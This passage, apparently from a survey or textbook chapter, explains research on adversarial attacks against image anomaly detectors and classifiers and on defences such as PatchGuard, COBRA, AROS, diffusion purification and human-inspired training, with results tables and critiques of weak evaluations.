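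### A stand-in for the memory bank

Memory-bank detectors are awkward to attack with PGD because the nearest stored vector can change at any step. The bank in the earlier example held (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 37 degrees apart. Suppose a normal patch lies between them, 15 degrees from the first. To raise the patch's score, the attacker moves it away from the first vector. At 20 degrees, it is closer to the second vector, so the gradient now points back toward the first, and the attack can oscillate without making progress. Real banks hold thousands of vectors in hundreds of dimensions, and these switches happen constantly.

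Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, got around this with a small neural network called the DistanceProbe, which imitates the memory bank. Their target was a detector of the AnomalyDINO type, with features from DINOv2 and a bank built from one to eight normal photographs. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker takes 50 other normal images, extracts their patch vectors and looks up each vector's true distance d to the bank.
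2. The attacker trains the probe, which has three layers, to predict log(1 + d) from a patch vector. The logarithm stops a few very large distances from dominating the training.
3. The attacker runs PGD through the probe and DINOv2 back to the pixels, raising the predicted distance of normal patches and lowering that of defective ones.

The probe's output changes smoothly as a patch moves, so an attacker can follow its gradient. The probe only has to rank patches by distance in roughly the right order. On images it was not trained on, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was above 0.85 for every product (1 would mean identical order). The attacker then gives the altered images to the real detector, which still uses its memory bank.

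A 20-step attack at ε = 8/255 lowered the real detector's AUROC on MVTec AD from 96.5–98.0%, depending on the number of reference photographs, to 20.8–25.8%. More reference photographs made little difference under attack. PatchCore's AUROC was lower, at 3.9%, but this is weak evidence about which detector is more robust, because Nafez and colleagues used a different feature network and 50 times as many steps. Their result also suggests that a bank's own gradient can sometimes be useful to an attacker who takes many steps.

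An attacker can also work without gradients. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a two-stage detector of radio jamming in industrial networks. In Square Attack, one of the attacks tested on it, the attacker submits altered signals, reads the resulting scores and keeps the changes that help. With 1,000 to 5,000 queries per signal, Square Attack evaded the detector more often than the white-box gradient attacks did. The gradients of the two stages pulled in conflicting directions, which hampered the gradient attacks but not Square Attack, which uses only the final score. Attacks transferred from a substitute model did much worse, and never got past the second stage when the researchers tested that stage alone. Hiding the score from outsiders may therefore protect a detector more than making its gradient hard to follow.

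### Images that only the model can recognise

The attacks described so far all make changes too small for a person to notice. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026), Borji studied the reverse case, in which a change is so large that people can no longer recognise the image but the classifier still labels it correctly. The method adjusts the image to keep the classifier confident in the original label. If the image comes within a minimum distance of the original, a projection moves it back out to that distance. Distance is measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

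On CIFAR-10, the classifier stayed 100% correct and almost fully confident at every distance, including 16, where the change is about as large as the image content itself. Five people who tried to name the objects did well at first and then failed:

| Distance from the original | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |

This was a very small pilot, with only 12 judgements at the largest distance, so the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 25%. The overall drop is still too large to be sampling error. At the two largest distances, participants chose "cannot tell" about four times in five.

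An out-of-distribution detector should flag an image that looks like coloured noise to people. Borji tested detectors on such images, with each threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%. The softmax and energy scores caught none of them, as expected, because both scores depend on the classifier's confidence. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses features instead, caught all of them. A nearest-neighbour detector also uses features, but it caught none because it measured cosine distance, and the altered images' feature vectors pointed in much the same direction as those of real photographs.

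Borji then let the attacker take the Mahalanobis detector into account. The adaptive attack minimises

(classifier's loss on the correct label) + λ · (Mahalanobis distance),

where λ sets how much weight evasion gets. At a distance of about 12, the results were:

| λ | Images that keep the correct label | Images the detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
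| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

A tiny weight was enough to reduce detection from 100% to 0% without making the attack less successful or the change smaller. The same images evaded a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji had fitted to different data, so the attacker needed the classifier that supplied the detector's features, but not the detector's exact means and covariances. The images also depend heavily on that classifier. A different network recognised only half of them at this distance, and 10% or less when the attack used larger photographs from ImageNet, a much bigger collection. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the detector caught at most half of the images even before the attacker adapted.

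One detector appeared to withstand the adaptive attack only because it flagged most images, including normal ones. It used a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one, and it flagged every altered image at every value of λ. But its threshold came from the same images as its covariances. A matrix fitted to a single class is estimated from fewer images and can fit their peculiarities closely, so those images look more typical than new ones do. As a result, the detector's false-positive rate on unseen normal images was 77% instead of 5%. After Borji reset the threshold on unseen images, the detector caught 95% of the ordinary altered images and none of the adaptive ones.

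### When evasion has a price

Borji's attacker could satisfy both goals at once, but some pairs of goals conflict. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a detector that transforms an image in several ways and checks whether the classifier's decision stays the same. Ordinary PGD at ε = 8/255 changed the classifier's prediction every time, and the detector distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 73%. When the attacker also aimed for stability, the attacked images became more stable than clean ones and AUROC fell to 5%, but only 9% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

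The attacker could fool the classifier or evade the detector, but rarely both. This result covers only one way of combining the two goals, and a better attack might find more images that meet both. Gursoy and Mansard gave their attacker a similar pair of goals when they tested their own detector. A factory camera that only passes or rejects parts isn't protected by the difficulty of meeting two goals, because the attacker only has to change its anomaly score.

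## Does training on attacks make a detector robust?

A factory can run PGD on its own detector before an attacker does. In adversarial training, engineers attack a model during training and train it on the altered images, so that it learns to get those right too. This is the standard defence for image classifiers, but it is harder to apply to anomaly detectors because their training data usually contain no anomalies to alter.

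### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise its average loss ℓ, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is a training image, y is its label and δ is the attacker's change. The software alternates between the two halves. Holding θ fixed, it runs PGD, typically for ten steps, to find a δ that makes the loss large. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts θ to make the loss small. Each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, and ten steps of PGD only approximate the maximum.

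If a detector trains only on normal images and its loss is the anomaly score, it can minimize the loss under any attack by giving every image a score of zero, though it then detects nothing. Practical detectors rule out that solution, but their training still protects only the scores of normal images from being raised, and does not make it harder for an attacker to lower the score of an anomaly.

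When Nafez and colleagues gave PatchCore an adversarially trained feature network, its AUROC on MVTec AD rose only from 3.9% to 14.3% under attack and fell from 99.1% to 92.3% on unaltered images. Adding attacked normal images to the memory bank did not help.

Outlier exposure trains the detector on example anomalies, real or synthetic, as well as normal data. In a simple version, a classifier with K normal classes gets one more class for outliers, and its output for that class serves as the anomaly score. PGD can then attack both normal images and outliers during training. But how well this works depends on how closely the training outliers represent the anomalies the detector will meet later.

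### Why training outliers should lie near the normal data

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari et al., 2024) analysed this choice with a simple model. Normal inputs form a Gaussian cloud around the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Real anomalies form an identical cloud around a point a, and training outliers form one around a point a′. The attacker can move any input a distance of up to ε. The best classifier for separating normal inputs from training outliers has a flat boundary halfway between their centres, ‖a′‖/2 from the origin.

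At test time, real anomalies replace the training outliers, but the boundary stays where it was. Only an input's position along the line from the origin to a′ matters. On that line, normal inputs centre on 0 and real anomalies on ‖a‖ cos θ, where θ now stands for the angle between a and a′. The attacker pushes normal inputs towards the boundary by ε and pulls anomalies back by the same amount. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the error rates are

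normal inputs flagged: 1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2 − ε)

anomalies missed: 1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε).

As the training outliers move away, false alarms become rarer and misses become more common. By the paper's Theorem 3.1, if ε is small and the training outliers are at least as far out as the real anomalies, misses increase faster than false alarms decrease, so the total error rises. For example, let the real anomalies lie at distance 4 in the same direction as the training outliers, with ε = 0.5.

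| Distance of training outliers | Boundary | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies missed | Average error | Average error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 34.6% | 25.0% |

In the last row, the boundary runs through the middle of the real anomalies, so the detector misses half of them without any attack and 69% with a push of 0.5.

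Training outliers can also be too close. At distance 2, the boundary lies at 1 and the average error is again 15.7%, but nearly all the errors are now false alarms. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, and an engineer who has never seen the real anomalies can't check that assumption.

The errors in the table all come from a badly placed threshold. The detector ranks inputs in the same order in all three rows, so its AUROC under attack would be about 98% in each. The ranking does depend on the direction of the training outliers. If the real anomalies lay at right angles to that direction, AUROC would be 50% without an attack and about 24% with one.

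A second theorem in the paper concerns the direction of the outliers, assuming very tight clouds and the worst possible position for the real anomalies at a given distance from the normal data. If the training outliers form a single cluster, the worst anomalies lie on the opposite side of the normal data, and the detector misses all of them. The best boundary is a sphere, and the error falls to zero, when the training outliers surround the normal data at that distance. Training outliers should therefore be varied as well as close to the normal data.

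### How RODEO makes near outliers

RODEO, the method in the paper, turns normal images into outliers. It starts with the name of the normal class, such as "screw", and uses a language tool to find related words, such as "nail". It discards words too close in meaning to the original and adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".

RODEO then alters the normal images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. For example, it takes a photograph of a screw and adds noise until the picture is a randomly chosen 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise. Less noise leaves the picture closer to the original, so varying the amount produces more varied results. The model then removes the noise. At each step of the removal, CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, steers the result towards one of the new labels. RODEO discards any result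 that still matches the original label too well, then adversarially trains a classifier on the normal images and the remaining outliers.

Mirzaei and colleagues also trained the same detector with other outliers. The table shows AUROC when PGD altered both normal images and anomalies, with ε = 8/255 for the small photographs and digits and 2/255 for the head scans and factory images.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 photographs | Handwritten digits | Head scans | MVTec AD |
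|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 15.2% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 69.3% | 42.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| RODEO's generated images | 70.2% | 94.6% | 68.6% | 14.9% |

Ready-made photographs worked almost as well as generated ones when the normal data were also everyday photographs. The ready-made photographs were much less useful for digits and useless for head scans, as one would expect if similarity to the normal data matters.

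RODEO did poorly on images of factory parts. Its AUROC on MVTec AD was only 61.5% without an attack and just 4.9% when Nafez and colleagues attacked it at ε = 8/255. This is probably because a text label affects the whole image, whereas a scratch may cover only a few dozen pixels.

### PatchGuard's artificial defects

PatchGuard, the detector that Nafez and colleagues designed, makes smaller changes. For each normal photograph, its training procedure has four steps:

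1. **Find the object.** An existing classifier produces a map of the pixels that most affect its decision, both for the photograph and for copies with slight changes in colour or noise. Multiplying the maps together leaves high values mainly on the object.
2. **Distort a patch.** The software picks a random point on the object and centres a tilted rectangle on it, with sides of 5% to 30% of the image's width and height. It applies severe distortions, such as heavy noise or warping, inside the rectangle only, so it knows exactly which pixels are "defective".
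3. **Attack the pair.** Ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 alter both the normal photograph and the distorted one.
4. **Train on all four images.** The network learns to label each of 256 patches as normal or defective. The score for a whole image is the average of its five highest patch scores.

The network is a vision transformer, in which the representation of each image patch draws on other patches according to attention weights. Nafez and colleagues had noticed that attacks did less damage when attention was widely spread, so they added a penalty to the loss that spreads these weights over more patches. Their mathematical argument for spreading attention gives only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, so it can't show that a large change is necessary. The experiments support the idea better, since a version with sparse attention scored only 51.7% under attack.

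On MVTec AD, PatchGuard's score fell from 88.1% on unaltered images to 71.1% under a 1,000-step PGD attack. Across eight datasets, it averaged 74.1% under attack, compared with 12.6% for the best undefended detector.

| Version | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Without adversarial training | 94.7% | 12.9% |
| Without the attention penalty | 89.3% | 60.7% |
| With synthetic defects made by GLASS's method | 83.2% | 62.0% |
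| With a convolutional network (ResNet-50) | 88.1% | 27.6% |

Adversarial training is necessary here but not enough. GLASS, one of the seven detectors from the earlier attack, already trains on synthetic defects. When Nafez and colleagues added adversarial training to it, it reached only 26.7% under attack, whereas PatchGuard reached 62.0% with the same kind of defect. The choice of network seems to matter more than the choice of defect. The comparison with ResNet-50 probably exaggerates the network's importance, though, because ResNet-50 had to score each patch without seeing the rest of the image.

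Robustness comes with lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. PatchCore then ranks a defective part below a sound one in fewer than 1% of pairs, while PatchGuard does so in about 12%. Adversarial training accounts for a little over half of that difference, and the rest is present without it. Under attack, PatchGuard still gets 29% of pairs wrong on average, ranging from 9.4% on toothbrushes to 56.8% on carpet.

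### Widening the gap between normal and anomalous

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) introduced COBRA, which also makes its outliers from normal images. COBRA applies at least two severe distortions to the whole picture, such as cutting it into shuffled squares or blurring it heavily. A statistical model of normal images checks the result, and COBRA tries again if the picture still looks normal.

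COBRA's loss differs more from PatchGuard's. A standard contrastive loss pulls together the feature vectors of two mildly altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of every other pair. Many of those other pairs are two normal images, so this spreads the normal group out, which can bring it closer to the anomalies. COBRA's loss adds a term that pushes each image away from its distorted version. On MVTec AD with ε = 2/255, the standard contrastive loss gave an AUROC of 58.7% under attack and COBRA's loss gave 68.2%. Adding an ordinary classification loss raised this to 75.1%, with 89.1% on unaltered images. Without artificial anomalies, the AUROC under attack was 10.8%.

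*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, by Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), takes an approach from control theory. Their detector, AROS, adversarially trains a classifier on the normal classes and fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors. It then draws artificial outliers from the low-probability regions of these Gaussians instead of generating outlier images. The feature vector z evolves according to a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), where h is a small neural network. Training aims to give normal inputs and outliers separate resting points, to which nearby vectors return.

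For instance, if dz/dt = −(z − z*), any deviation from the resting point z* is multiplied by e⁻ᵗ after time t. After 5 units of time, which AROS uses, less than 1% of an attacker's change to the features would remain. A real network follows this pattern only approximately. The training loss encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, and the theorems behind it apply only near a resting point. A large enough change could therefore still make the detector classify an anomaly as normal.

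With CIFAR-10 as normal data and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as anomalies, AROS scored 88.2% on unaltered images and 80.1% under attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 75.6% and 37.8% for RODEO. AROS's score under attack fell to 17.6% when an ordinary loss replaced its stability loss, and to 56.7% when ordinary features replaced its adversarially trained ones. Using random noise as the outliers lowered the score by less than four points, so the outliers' nearness to the normal data mattered much less for AROS than for RODEO.

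A system that shrinks deviations may also shrink the gradients that PGD needs, so a high score could merely reflect a weak attack. Some evidence counts against this. AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that includes a gradient-free search, lowered the score only to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. But at a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, AROS had a false-positive rate of 39.3% without an attack and 45.2% with one, which would be far too high for detecting rare anomalies.

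### Removing the attack from a frozen detector

Adversarial training of a large network takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to remove the attacker's changes from an image before passing it to an ordinary detector. For classifiers, a diffusion model can do this by adding noise to the image and then removing the noise together with the attack. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, found that this also removes the defects an anomaly detector is meant to find. They put such a diffusion model in front of a detector that scored 100% on unaltered toothbrushes and 0% under attack at ε = 2/255.

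| Purification steps | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.6% | 32.2% |
| 25 | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 74.7% | 34.2% |
| 200 | 47.5% | 9.4% |

Light purification left too much of the attack, but heavy purification removed the defects from the toothbrush images. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the amount of repair as the anomaly score. If the diffusion model removes both the defect and the attack, the repaired image still differs from the original wherever there was a defect.

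Khan and Krawczyk built a defence for the detector they had attacked, which compares DINOv2 features with a memory bank from a few normal photographs. They left DINOv2 unchanged and added two components. DINOv2 divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and PGD fits its changes to this grid. One component, PatchShift, therefore shifts where the grid falls on the image. It makes eight views of the image, seven of them with up to 7 rows and 7 columns of pixels cut from the top and left, and takes the median distance to the memory bank at each position across the views.

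FeaturePurifier is a small network h that corrects each feature vector before the search of the memory bank. With p as the vector of a clean patch and p̃ as the vector of the same patch after an attack or random noise, its training minimises the average of

‖h(p̃) − p‖² + ‖h(p) − p‖².

The first term rewards undoing the change, and the second penalises any alteration of clean vectors. All the training data come from the same few normal photographs as the memory bank, so the network might have learned to erase defects, as the diffusion purifier did. This hardly happened on MVTec AD, where AUROC on unaltered images with four photographs per product was 97.7% with the defence and 97.5% without it.

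The attack that had cut the undefended detector's score to 25.8% left the defended one at 76.2%. FeaturePurifier alone scored slightly higher, at 78.4%, but adding PatchShift made the detector much better at locating defects under attack. An adaptive attacker, who averaged gradients over random shifts and followed them through FeaturePurifier, reduced the defended detector's score to 67.1%. This is still a large improvement for a method that never trains on an anomaly. The lack of anomalies to train on is therefore less of an obstacle when the defence learns to correct features instead of learning a new boundary.

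### Comparing the defences

The published results on MVTec AD look similar, but they come from different tests.

| Defence | Normal training images | Budget ε | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RODEO, tested by Nafez and colleagues | All | 8/255 | 61.5% | 4.9% |
| COBRA | All | 2/255 | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| PatchGuard | All | 2/255 | 90.1% | 80.3% |
| PatchGuard | All | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% |
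| PatchGuard, tested by Khan and Krawczyk | All | 8/255 | 92.7% | 68.3% |
| PatchShift and FeaturePurifier, adaptive attack | 4 per product | 8/255 | 97.7% | 67.1% |

COBRA scores higher under attack than PatchGuard's usual 71.1% only because its attacker had a quarter of the budget. At the same budget, PatchGuard leads by five points. Khan and Krawczyk's defence keeps far more of its accuracy on unaltered images and needs only four photographs per product, but it benefits from DINOv2's earlier training on a very large image collection, whereas PatchGuard's network started from random weights.

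The two defences may not be equally robust. Khan and Krawczyk's attack did less damage to its undefended target than Nafez and colleagues' attack did to any of theirs, so a stronger attack might lower the 67.1% further. The ranking also changes with the data. On VisA, the other set of product photographs, Khan and Krawczyk measured 75.8% for PatchGuard under attack and about 62% for their own defence.

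Some of the reported attacks clearly missed the worst case. PatchGuard's AUROC on capsules was 71.8% on unaltered images and 79.6% on attacked ones, and COBRA's on carpet rose from 60.7% to 84.9% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so the score under the best possible attack can't be higher than the score without one. Capping these results at the unaltered scores would lower PatchGuard's average by less than one point and COBRA's by less than two. But if PGD missed the worst case on these products, it may also have done so on others where the score didn't rise. Similarly, the adaptive attack on Khan and Krawczyk's defence did slightly less damage on VisA than the ordinary one, although the adaptive attacker knew more.

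### Attacks that were not part of the training

Models trained on ten-step PGD seem to resist more than the particular changes that PGD makes. Nafez and colleagues tested PatchGuard on MVTec AD with five other attacks, including AutoAttack and two attacks designed for networks that label every pixel, and its AUROC stayed between 69.2% and 74.8%. COBRA's AUROC stayed between 74.8% and 83.4% under six attacks, one of which did not use the model's parameters. All of these attacks could change each pixel by only a few brightness levels, so they were different ways of searching for the same kind of change.

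Nafez and colleagues also tried a different limit, on the length of the whole change, measured in the same way as the distances in Borji's experiments. PatchGuard kept 77.2% at the largest length they tried, about 0.5. This was an easy test, because PatchGuard had trained against changes of up to 8/255 in each of an image's 150,000 values, which gives a length of about 12. Doubling the per-pixel limit to 16/255 is a harder test, and it reduced Khan and Krawczyk's defence from 76.2% to 67.0% under the ordinary attack.

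Some evidence suggests that robustness to attacks extends to accidental damage. Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 common kinds of corruption to the CIFAR images, including blur, fog and heavy compression. The AUROC of four undefended detectors fell by 13 to 28 points on average, while AROS and RODEO, which are designed to resist attacks, lost 6 and 5. Another detector designed to resist attacks lost 24, so adversarial training does not ensure this benefit. A detector that resists ordinary blur may also still fail when someone chooses the blur to hide a particular defect. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical-world changes for future work.

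## Does training a model to see like a person make it harder to fool?

An attack that changes each pixel by a few brightness levels can make a classifier label a dog as a car, while a person still sees a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute this to a mismatch between how people and networks classify images. Training on labelled photographs makes a network agree with people on most images, but an attacker can search for images where the two disagree. If this mismatch is the cause, making networks classify more like people should leave attackers fewer such images to find. Most tests of this idea use classifiers, but they still matter for anomaly detection because detectors such as PatchCore take their features from a classifier.

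### Texture and shape

One popular explanation is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. An attacker limited to small changes can disturb the fine pattern of a surface but can hardly alter an object's outline, so a network that depends on texture should be easier to fool.

The main evidence comes from pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Researchers count how often a network names each and calculate

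shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network names the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 50 and something else in 20, its shape bias is 30/80, or 0.375. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, give typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for networks and about 0.96 for adults.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this test is unfair to networks. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, and it often brings colours and pieces of outline with it. People in the original experiment answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

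Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a three-by-three grid destroys the overall shape, and shuffling a six-by-six grid also destroys the shapes of parts. An ordinary network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% after the three-by-three shuffle, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. Twenty people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second kept 76% of their accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle. On this evidence, the network depended mostly on the shapes of small parts.

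The comparison between texture and shape is slightly uneven, because the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the measured shape. This imbalance doesn't affect the gap between people and the network, which were compared after the same shuffle. But that gap depends on how engineers train the network, since a modern training recipe raised the same design's score from 28% to 62%.

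### The developmental visual diet

Lu and colleagues suspect that networks learn the wrong features because they train on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. Newborn babies have blurred sight, poor sensitivity to contrast and little colour vision, all of which improve over years. The developmental visual diet imitates this by degrading each training image to match a simulated age, from birth to 25 years:

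1. **Blur.** The software smooths the image according to the sharpness of human sight at that age. For an image 224 pixels wide, the blur has a radius of about 9 pixels at 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels at normal adult vision (20/20).
2. **Contrast.** A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The software deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold, which drops with age.
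3. **Colour.** The software mixes the image with a grey copy of itself. A simulated newborn gets only the grey copy, and an adult gets full colour.

The threshold in the second step is

T = β · P · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the age in months, C is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. One version of the diet uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. If C is 0 at birth, the software deletes every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. When C reaches 1, it deletes nothing.

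Each pass through the training images advances the simulated age by one, two or four months, depending on the version. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the version that most favored shape raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. A milder version reached 0.70 and classified 65% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 63% for the standard network. A version in between reached 0.83 and lost about four points of accuracy.

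Earlier work on this idea had concentrated on blur. When Lu and colleagues trained networks on parts of the diet, contrast turned out to matter much more:

| What develops during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Their explanation is that strong patterns carry the overall structure of a scene, while weak ones carry mostly texture, even when they are coarse. Blurring removes fine patterns, strong or weak, but the contrast threshold removes weak patterns. Each partial diet had only one training run, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 may be due to chance. The jump to 0.73 is probably too large to be explained that way.

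The order of the images matters too. Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network trained on the same range of degraded images but in no particular order. Averaged over three training runs, shape bias was then markedly lower from a simulated age of 20 months onwards. The benefit of the diet therefore doesn't come only from training on a variety of poor images.

A separate test used 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the outline of an object like a cat or a teapot. The network trained on the strongest version of the diet identified 36.21% of the hidden shapes, compared with 8.71% for the standard network and 14.32% for a network trained on photographs with swapped textures, a known way to get a high shape bias. Even the best network missed almost two-thirds of the shapes. The test is useful evidence because it doesn't share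 the flaws that Burgert and colleagues found in the texture experiment.

### Attacks of a quarter of a brightness level

Lu and colleagues also attacked their networks, using PGD and two attacks that take a single gradient step. The table shows accuracy at the largest budget they tried for each attack.

| Attack | Largest budget | Standard training | Developmental diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, limit per pixel (FGSM) | 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
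| One step, usually with a limit on the length of the whole change (FGM) | 0.3 | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

The improvement is large, but it was measured against attacks with tiny budgets. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels, and the usual ε = 8/255 is 31 times as large. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the attacked picture could remove such a change by rounding. FGM's budget limits the overall length of the change to 0.3, which is only a fifth of a level per pixel value when spread evenly over 150,000 values. Accuracy with the diet had already fallen to 40% or less under these attacks, which suggests that it would fall much further at 8/255.

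Lu and colleagues' black-box attacks were three kinds of random noise, none of which searches for the network's mistakes. They also report no adaptive attack. That matters less than the attack budgets, because the diet changes only the training and adds nothing to the finished network that would obstruct PGD.

Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, while networks trained on the diet did better against random noise and most kinds of accidental damage, and needed less than a quarter of the computing time. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, the diet roughly doubled the accuracy of standard training. The evidence that it helps in these conditions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps against an attacker.

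A preference for shape could even harm some anomaly detectors, because an anomaly such as a cut in a carpet changes the texture but not the outline. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture, than networks for everyday photographs did. Lu and colleagues tested the recognition of objects and faces, which can usually be identified by their outlines.

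### Do more human-like networks resist attacks better?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general link between human-likeness and security in 118 existing vision models scored on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, others compare its answers with people's, and the rest measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. The researchers then ran AutoAttack on every model, keeping the perturbation limits small (0.25/255 to 1/255) so that the models would not all fail.

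Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models, and similarity to people's answers explained 7%, only at the smallest budget. At the larger budgets, on many of the benchmarks that compare answers, models that answered more like people tended to be easier to fool.

The best single predictors all concerned texture and shape, including the share of shape answers on the pictures with swapped textures. This gives the texture hypothesis some support. But a correlation across existing models can't show that raising shape bias would make a given model more robust, because some training methods may increase both.

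An experiment that changes the training gives better evidence of a cause. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks trained to classify images while also matching human brain responses to them. These networks resisted attacks better than ordinary networks and better than controls trained to match random signals or brain responses to the wrong images, so the gain came from the content of the brain data. Matching a later stage of visual processing helped more than matching V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

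Hoak and colleagues left out seven models whose first layers simulate V1, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Earlier work had reported that these models were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the simulated layers merely interfered with the gradients that attacks follow.

### A defence modelled on eye movements

The same problem affected Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence. They suggest that the constant tiny movements of human eyes make vision more robust by giving the brain many slightly different views of an object. Their classifier receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast.

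The defence also takes a prediction from many layers of the network instead of only the last, because an attack that makes the final answer "car" often leaves the middle layers favouring "dog". A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. Suppose three layers give these logits:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 0 | 12 |
| Mean | 3 | 4.7 |

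The mean gives "car" because one fooled layer outweighs the other two. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's row, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −3) and (−12, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes nothing here because both are already 0, and takes a middle-ranked value for each class. With the median, "dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −3, so the answer is "dog".

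Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without any adversarial training, was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, close to the best known defences. When they attacked the network with no limit on how much the image could change, the images came to look like the target class to people. They took this as a further sign of robustness because they hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

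Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that much of the defence's apparent robustness came from testing it with weak attacks. Because the random noise and CrossMax made the gradient erratic, the team altered images to fool a copy of the network that used a plain mean in place of CrossMax, then gave those images to the real network. They also averaged each gradient over many random versions of the input. The table shows the accuracy of the publicly released version of the defence on 100 test images as they added each improvement to the attack.

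| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, through the copy with a plain mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. Each round of the attack applied its 8-level limit to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so after 20 rounds a pixel could have moved by 160 levels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the mistake, and the table comes from the corrected version. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger form of the defence under a correctly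 limited attack. That is a real gain over an undefended network but less than half the original figure.

Zhang and colleagues accept that people can interpret attacks on many robust networks. But an interpretable attack does not show that a network is robust, since some of their own successful attacks on this defence were also easy to interpret. They conclude that arguments based on human vision can help researchers think of a defence but are not reliable evidence that it works.

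### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

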